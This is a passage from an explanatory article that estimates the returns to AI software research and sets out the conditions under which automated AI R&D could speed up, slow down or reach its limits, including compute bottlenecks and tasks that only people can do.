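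A single growth rate can narrow the range for r from 0.027–37.5 to 0.82–2.42 because the equation ties r closely to the ratio of growth rates, and because Erdil and colleagues chose their starting assumptions so that effort and technology would typically both grow exponentially. The intervals therefore show the uncertainty that remains if the equation is correct and the number of authors is the right measure of effort, two assumptions that cannot be checked with one data point.

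All four medians are above 1, but the chess estimate is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language summary of the study, gives the chess result more weight because its data are much better. It calls values above 1 very plausible for software, but not strong evidence that software progress could accelerate without better hardware.

### How fast do AI algorithms improve?

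To estimate r for AI language models, researchers first need the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which they can't observe directly. One way to estimate it is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it. For example, the time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Another approach is to compare many AI models, estimate how much of their improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Suppose a model had to be trained on 300 units of compute to score 60 on a test with 2024 algorithms, but only 100 units with 2025 algorithms. Algorithms have then become three times as efficient, so a model trained on 400 units in 2025 would be as good as one trained on 1,200 units with 2024 algorithms. AI researchers call the 1,200 units the model's effective compute.

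Like total factor productivity, algorithmic progress measured this way is a residual, so any mistake in the other figures ends up in it. Erdil and colleagues mention, for example, a study that found Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another data set, with a higher estimate of China's output in 1978, gives growth close to zero. Similarly, if an AI company trained a model with twice as much compute as outsiders believe, the outsiders will think its algorithms are twice as good as they are.

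Published rates range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, though some estimates are lower. Cunningham and colleagues list several. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, improved 3-fold a year. A 2025 study led by Parker Whitfill found a 3.5-fold yearly gain for the whole process, which also includes later training and other refinements, and in 2026 Ho estimated that gain at 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a little over 6-fold a year.

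Each rate implies a different r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 6.3-fold (doubling every 4.5 months) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

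The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training, and companies have improved the later stages as well as pretraining. But the 3.5-fold and 10-fold estimates both cover the whole process, so the gap between them must have other causes. Progress may have sped up after companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Outsiders also know little about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024, so recent estimates are especially uncertain.

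All these rates concern the compute needed to train a model. For automated research, the compute needed to run a model arguably matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. Nobody knows whether r is the same for training efficiency and running efficiency.

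### How fast does research effort grow?

AI companies use both researchers and compute, so a measure of their research effort has to combine the two. Cunningham and colleagues average the two growth rates, weighting each by how much companies spend on that input. They reason that a company would move money from salaries to chips if an extra dollar of chips produced more progress. Once moving money no longer helps, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%.

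In their rough calculation, staff and compute for experiments each triple every year. Research effort then triples too, whatever share of spending goes to each. Algorithmic efficiency also triples, so r is 1.

Ho and Whitfill did a similar calculation for OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article that Epoch AI published in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. In 2024 it spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on compute for research, which makes the share of compute 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include shares given to employees and use a broader definition of research. They settle on 67%. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold, or 1.1 in logarithms, so

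r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

if compute and staff are the only inputs.

Both calculations leave out the compute companies use to run AI systems that help with research, because there are no public figures on its share of spending. That share may no longer be small. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If this kind of compute made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, effort would grow more than fourfold, and r would be about 0.76 instead of 1.

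### Ho and Whitfill's main estimates

Ho and Whitfill also applied the Bayesian method to three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. As before, the only output data were average rates of algorithmic progress. They measured research effort using OpenAlex, selecting publications by topic. For language models, they selected those labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They describe the measure as the number of papers, but Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of authors.

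The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from evidence like this. Chan and colleagues say it suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent a radical acceleration once AI research is fully automated, though they stress that the data are limited. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill say only that an acceleration is hard to rule out, and they devote most of their article to problems with their own numbers.

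The exponents behind these estimates are a reason to be cautious about them. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would immediately make discovery 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be below 1, and Ho and Whitfill call values this high unrealistic and attribute them to the lack of data.

In Erdil and colleagues' version of the exercise, the 90% interval for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. The starting assumption already had a median of 1 and allowed very high values, and a single growth rate can do little to rule those values out. So the estimate of λ = 1.40 probably reflects mostly the starting assumptions and isn't good evidence that AI researchers are unusually good at working together.

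r can be right even if λ and β are both wrong, as long as they are wrong in the same proportion. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, r would still be about 1.4. But the speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which would be 0.14 instead of 0.39. A forecast based on Ho and Whitfill's average exponents could therefore greatly overstate the speed of an acceleration, even if r is right.

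### Which way are the estimates biased?

The most serious problem is that AI researchers were getting much more compute every year while they made these discoveries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. An estimate that counts only authors attributes to them progress that depended on more compute, so it overstates r for a future in which the number of AI researchers grows quickly but the number of chips doesn't. Some of the best algorithms also help only at a large scale, as the section "What could hold back research done by AI?" describes.

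Ho and Whitfill illustrate how large this bias could be. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the third that comes from labour can grow, so r has to be divided by three. This lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even these lower figures assume that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute.

Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to follow instructions or solve problems in steps. Most estimates of r ignore both post-training and improvements in the tools models use, so they understate how fast AI software improves. In the table of growth rates above, raising the yearly gain from 3-fold to 10-fold doubles r, as long as the measure of effort already includes the people who work on post-training.

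Ideas from other fields can bias estimates of r in either direction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip over some of a network's layers. Research on computer vision contributed a lot to that idea, but a count of papers about language leaves that research out. Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty with the price of light, which fell thanks to better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They dropped the case because they couldn't work out which research to count.

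The direction of this bias depends on how fast the missing research grew. Suppose the number of language researchers doubles every year while algorithms become three times as efficient, so r appears to be 1.6. If half of the useful research happens in a neighbouring field that grows by only 30% a year, total effort grows by about 60% a year and the true r is 2.3. If the neighbouring field grows faster than the one being counted, the true r is lower than it appears. Ho and Whitfill think the true r is probably higher than it appears in their OpenAI figures, because academic research has grown more slowly than research inside AI companies.

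Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that algorithms improved at a constant rate. If reasoning models sped up progress, the ratio of growth rates understates r. The ratio also understates r if the thousands of people who recently entered AI research are less productive than those already there, because useful effort then grew more slowly than the number of authors.

These biases don't simply cancel out. Only the correction for compute has been quantified, even roughly, and it alone would lower every central estimate from above 1 to below 1. Whether that correction is right depends mainly on how well AI labour can replace compute for experiments, and we can't learn that by counting papers more carefully.

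### Could experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments instead.

To measure how much AI progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, researchers could train models with an old algorithm on new data and with a new algorithm on old data, then compare the results. If most of the gains came from the data, a software-driven acceleration would be less likely, unless AI systems could also improve the data, such as by filtering it or building better training exercises.

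Another experiment would give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to the most promising projects, which makes compute look more useful than it is. It would also create the sharp differences in inputs that past data lack. If some teams, chosen at random, also got more researchers, comparing their output with that of other teams would give a direct estimate of λ. Erdil and colleagues searched Stockfish's history for a change in the amount of testing that was unrelated to how promising the ideas were, but found nothing suitable.

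Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms that work in small models keep working in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make discoveries with small experiments and need less compute. But checking this eventually requires training a very large model, which only a few companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. Companies could use AI systems in place of some of the human researchers in such an experiment, or they could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be less reliable than an experiment, but managers know things about their own projects that outsiders can't learn from counting papers.

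*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what experiments can show in the next year or two. Today's AI systems probably can't do every part of AI research, so their contribution will level off when they reach the parts they can't do. An experiment would then find diminishing returns even if a later system that could do every part would not face them. This is a good objection to experiments that test whether progress accelerates as AI agents get more resources. It matters less for experiments on the role of data or on whether small-scale results carry over to large models, because those experiments don't depend on AI doing the research.

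## What happens to the pace of progress when AI does the research?

The best-known answer is that progress would accelerate rapidly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

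Self-improving AI leads to an explosion only if its research capacity grows faster than the work needed for each further improvement. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to develop software that lets the same chips run 2,000 of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the 2,000 finish the next one in nine months, and the 4,000 who come after them need less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the 2,000 need 18 months and the 4,000 need 27, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps improving itself.

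In an earlier essay, Good (1962) assumed, very optimistically, that once people could build a machine with the intelligence of a baby, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would get them a baby Newton or better. They could educate this machine and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If improvements are that cheap, an intelligence explosion follows. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find.

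### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues derive the condition for the simplest case, in which AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and nothing else holds progress back. Let A measure how efficiently AI systems run. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is therefore proportional to A:

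E = k · A

where k depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate, g = θ · E^λ / A^β, gives

g = θ · k^λ · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvement is harder. The growth rate therefore rises if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

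This condition is easier to meet than the one for a fixed number of human researchers, which requires φ to be above 1. Because β = 1 − φ, AI researchers only need φ + λ to be above 1. If φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, progress would slow with a constant human workforce but accelerate with AI researchers running on a constant number of chips. The exponents that Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess program Stockfish, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, fall just short of the condition, so each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before.

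*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also puts the condition in terms of accumulated work. In these terms, r is the number of times technology doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose r is 1.2 and λ is 1. By the time total research has doubled, the AI workforce has grown 2^1.2 = 2.3-fold. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce does it in 13% less time.

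Their historical example is the human population. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it, so the food supply grew faster than the population. Population growth has slowed since the late 1960s, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer led to more people. An AI company could similarly break its feedback loop by using more efficient software to serve customers instead of running more AI researchers.

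### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39 = 1.31 and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

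The first column of the table shows this example. The other two start from the same 4.5 months but use different exponents.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 | λ = 0.80, β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 87% | 115% |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 3.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 12 days | 1.3 months | 16 months |
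| Time until progress is ten times as fast | 17 months | 32 months | Never |
| Total improvement in A by then | 370-fold | 134,000-fold | – |

The second column halves both exponents, since a λ of 1.40 is probably too high. Although r is the same, the tenfold speed-up then takes almost twice as long and requires a far larger improvement in the algorithms. A has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(λ − β)) before progress is ten times as fast, which is 370 in the first case and 134,000 in the second. The second acceleration is therefore much more likely to run into some limit on the way.

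In the last column, r is below 1 and progress slows gradually. A company in that position would double A four times in the first 22 months, compared with five times at a constant pace. Outsiders would find it hard to tell for the first year or two that progress was slowing.

r also leaves out the jump in effort when AI takes over the research. Davidson and colleagues treat this initial speed-up as a separate quantity from the acceleration that may follow it, and Chan and colleagues' example doesn't include one, because it starts from today's pace. The jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to a researcher's working day, the chips could run 20 million researchers, or anywhere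 from 2 million to 200 million allowing for the uncertainty. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current ones.

A much more cautious assumption is that research effort rises only tenfold. With λ = 0.8, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast. If β is 1, it then slows, but it doesn't return to the old pace until A has improved 10,000-fold. That improvement takes a little over two years, instead of the five it would have taken at the old pace. So an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a large burst of progress. The size of the burst depends on λ and on the obstacles covered in the section "What could hold back research done by AI?"

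### More researchers or better ones?

The step from A to E assumes that better algorithms mean more AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the machines never get any cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more.

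Having more researchers may not make up for lower ability. If research effort is a single quantity, as in the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible. The same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI system.

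If more researchers can't make up for lower ability, though, a gain in ability adds more to research effort than the simple model assumes. Research effort can be written as E = k · A^η, where η is the percentage by which E rises when A rises by 1%. Progress then accelerates if λ · η is larger than β. With λ = 0.8, β = 1 and η = 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With η = 1.5, each takes 13% less time. Chan and colleagues mention this as a reason the true r could be higher than existing estimates, but there is no agreed way to measure η.

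Davidson and colleagues avoid the problem by converting gains in ability into gains in efficiency. If a more capable system helps with research as much as halving the old system's running cost would, they count it as one doubling of efficiency. This keeps the equation simple, but somebody still has to judge how much the new system helps. And if the new system solves a problem that no number of copies of the old one could solve, no cut in the old system's running cost would be equivalent.

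Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If research consists of ten tasks and AI can do eight, making it a hundred times as efficient at those eight still leaves people to do the other two, which soon limit the pace of research. If AI instead learns the ninth task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover nine tasks rather than eight. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. For efficiency, the condition is again that r be above 1.

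Tadepalli estimates an equivalent ratio of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1. He bases it on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects how widely published estimates differ.

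Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the simulations, but this result also depends on treating long tasks as hard and short ones as easy. Choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes yet be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, the estimate for capability is too high. The model also retains part of the problem it was built to solve. Within each task, it treats outstanding work the same as adequate work done efficiently, so an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher appears only as an efficient one.

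### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run?

If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run a model, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training instead lets the company train a more capable model on those chips. This doesn't directly add researchers, and more capable models are often larger, so they take more compute to run.

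Chan and colleagues derive the condition r > 1 in both cases. For training, however, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption matters because existing estimates of r for AI are mostly based on training efficiency.

Tadepalli's data give some idea of how r might differ for running efficiency. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year. Comparing this rate with the growth of research staff gives an r of about 1.4. Averaging in three estimates of training efficiency lowers it to 1.07. But the 3.2-fold figure comes from the prices of a small set of freely available models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. That range alone would put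 r anywhere between 0.5 and 2.2.

### Why progress can't become infinite

When r is above 1, the doublings in the equation get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' example, A becomes infinite after about 19 months. A rises as the computing power needed for a given result falls, so an infinite A would mean an AI system that runs on no computing power.

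Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He compares the equation to the formula for exponential growth, which can describe a population well until overcrowding sets in. An equation that fails at 19 months may still be a good guide to the first 12, but forecasters need to know what makes it fail to judge how long they can trust it.

One reason is that improvement happens in rounds. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and after four years their speed is infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds still take almost four years, but after that speed doubles once a month. It then grows 4,096-fold every year but never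 becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fits into any period and each adds a finite amount.

Even if the rounds have no minimum length, progress may not become infinite by a fixed date. If they last a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. Infinite progress by a fixed date requires rounds that shrink faster than this. Ord considers it highly unlikely that researchers could shorten the rounds indefinitely, so he expects that progress could become faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

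Rising growth rates in data on AI progress are not enough to justify fitting a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, its growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever, and the measure would still be finite on every date.

Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the equation mostly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. It may not hold when research effort is vastly larger, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. For example, even ten million researchers would have to wait for the result of the first experiment before they could plan the second.

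### How far away are the limits?

Even if rounds had no minimum length, r would eventually have to fall below 1. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and A can't keep doubling as programs approach it. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe accelerating growth as always being part of an S-shaped curve.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how an acceleration ends, using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another while it is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. In his main scenario, the divisor is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to a limit on progress. If the feedback has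 a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit, and reaches 1 at 60% of the way. The self-amplifying phase therefore ends well before progress reaches the limit. A major scientific advance could move the limit further out and start another such phase.

Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion before physical limits do. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program of any kind, and the available training data may lack information that some skills require. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the greatest possible intelligence, and explosions that started from different systems could stop at different levels.

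Chan and colleagues say that the distance to the limits is uncertain, but past progress gives some sense of scale. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold. The first example in the table needs a smaller improvement, 370-fold, for progress to become ten times as fast. The second needs a 134,000-fold improvement, almost 200 times what researchers achieved in those seven years, and they have already used some of the easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions two of these, removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

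## What could hold back research done by AI?

An acceleration in AI research could end long before software reached its limits, because research depends on more than the number of researchers. The condition that r be above 1 rests on the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. It might not if the work also needs human judgement, more chips for experiments, or time for one experiment to finish before the next can start. Some of these obstacles could stop an acceleration altogether, while others would only delay it or limit how fast progress becomes.

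### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days, with 90 spent on programming and analysis and 10 on deciding what to try next. If AI does the programming and analysis instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so research speeds up tenfold at most. Most of the time savings come early. An AI system ten times as fast as the person at programming and analysis cuts the project to 19 days, and one a hundred times as fast cuts it to about 11. A system a thousand times as fast saves less than one additional day.

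Economists usually study this problem with a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the model, an economy has to complete many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and extra output on one task can't easily make up for a shortfall on another. As the machines get faster, the tasks left to people take up a growing share of the time and cost, until they limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect. According to Tadepalli, who applies the model to AI research, this effect is why the three economists emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

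Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones on AI in research and development for the point that each addition of computing power for AI researchers is worth less if computing power grows much faster than the human workforce. The 100-day project shows the same pattern.

The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs its full ten days of human decisions. In practice, cheap labour on one task can often save some labour on another. A team that can test twenty ideas overnight doesn't have to think so hard about which one to test first. How far this goes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. In Tadepalli's version of the model, if people still have to do a fraction h of the work, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

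(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With h = 0.1, the limit is tenfold if σ is 0, a hundredfold if σ is 0.5, and about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, which he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation. If σ is 0.83, the top of his range, the limit is about 760,000-fold. The last tenth of the work could therefore limit research severely or hardly matter. Economists have mostly had to take their values of σ from studies of machines and workers in the wider economy.

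The limit also rises if AI keeps learning to do more of the remaining tasks. AI never does all of the research in Tadepalli's model, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough. On his main estimates, each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the human share falls by a factor of about 2.5, for example from 10% to 4%, and the limit rises about 11-fold.

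This assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones. If 5% of the work always needed people, the limit would stop rising at about 2,200 times the output of an all-human workforce, again with σ at 0.61. Tasks that AI is slow to learn would delay an acceleration, and any it never learns would eventually stop it, though perhaps only after an enormous increase in research.

### Compute for experiments

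Tadepalli's model covers only how well AI labour replaces human labour. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train some models to test it. If the number of chips doesn't grow, a million AI researchers may have to share the compute that a thousand people used to use for their experiments.

More researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or discarding weak ideas before testing them. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. The table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises and compute stays the same, assuming both inputs have equal weight at the start.

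| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

Below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve nothing without extra compute. Above 1, they can always make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for self-sustaining acceleration when the number of chips is fixed:

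- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight of labour has to be above 1. This is the correction for compute that led Ho and Whitfill to divide r by three.
- If σ is below 1, φ has to be above 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it will buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Their data contain 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

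They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute by the amount of calculation, σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

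The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's best model grows to need 100 times as much compute, and the company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. If we measure compute in calculations, a tenfold fall in price came with a hundredfold increase in use per researcher, so σ is 2. But an experiment the size of the company's best model now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and each researcher still runs the same number of them, so σ is 0 if we measure compute in experiments.

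The right answer depends on whether researchers need experiments that large. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but they point out that if that version were correct, accounting for the size of the best models shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed completely.

### How good is the evidence on σ?

The data for both versions are thin. They cover only four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the figures. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of R&D compute and experiments took the rest.

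Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant throughout, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio is especially problematic for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed, so only changes in staff numbers could show how companies responded to prices.

Whitfill and Wu checked whether their results depended on particular years, companies or wage estimates. The estimates from the two versions stayed far apart when they left out 2024, used only DeepMind, or kept only the years from 2020 onwards. But in one check, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

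Hiring costs could also distort the estimates. A company that can't find and train researchers quickly may buy chips instead, even if it would rather have more people. Its compute per researcher then rises because hiring is slow, which makes compute and researchers look like better substitutes than they are. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for some other biases by using only the wage differences that local pay levels predict, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13, but slow hiring could still affect these.

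Economists have estimated σ between labour and capital in the wider economy for much longer. Tadepalli reports that growth models based on those estimates use values from 0.5 to 0.67, which would make compute a serious bottleneck if AI research were similar. But AI research may differ, because a researcher who is short of compute can design a smaller experiment, while a factory worker without a lathe has few alternatives.

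Better algorithms might also ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Suppose each doubling of A allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles too, even if σ is 0, and the condition for acceleration is again r above 1. The number of experiments wouldn't double if each one always had to be nearly as large as the company's best model, because the company would use the same improvements to make that model better. To run more experiments, it would have to stop improving its largest models for a while and use the freed compute for experiments instead.

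AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest ones, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing and interpreting small experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, counts such improvement as a way for AI to speed up research, separate from doing more work per chip.

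A shortage of compute for experiments would stop self-sustaining acceleration if σ is below 1 and experiments don't become more informative or need less compute. AI would still bring a one-time speed-up, as in the top rows of the table, but then progress would depend on how fast companies added chips. If σ is 1 or higher, the shortage would slow acceleration or make it harder to start.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

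Compute may also determine how much a better algorithm helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models without one or more of the techniques developers had adopted during that period, and measured how much extra compute the models needed to do equally well.

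Most of the techniques tested saved less than half the compute individually. Together, including the change from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their individual gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for untested techniques, such as better training data, the total gain was below 100-fold.

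Most of the missing improvement seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One is the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues demanded better performance. They calculate that it reached 352-fold with the training budgets of 2023. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which gives a 3.7-fold improvement at those budgets. With the smaller techniques included, the total improvement is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone with a small training budget, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would provide in ten years.

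These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than leading models have, and a small error in the trend would change the 352-fold estimate a lot. The improvement that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is also 6.5 times the total they found. Even when they varied the estimated trend by 25% in either direction, however, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress they could explain.

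If this pattern continues, a company with a fixed number of chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the historical record suggests. It might also miss the best ones, because an algorithm that helps mainly at a large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two equations for AI capability, C, where T is the compute used for training. The usual assumption is C = A · T, so doubling the quality of the algorithms always doubles capability. The alternative is

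C = min(A, T) · T

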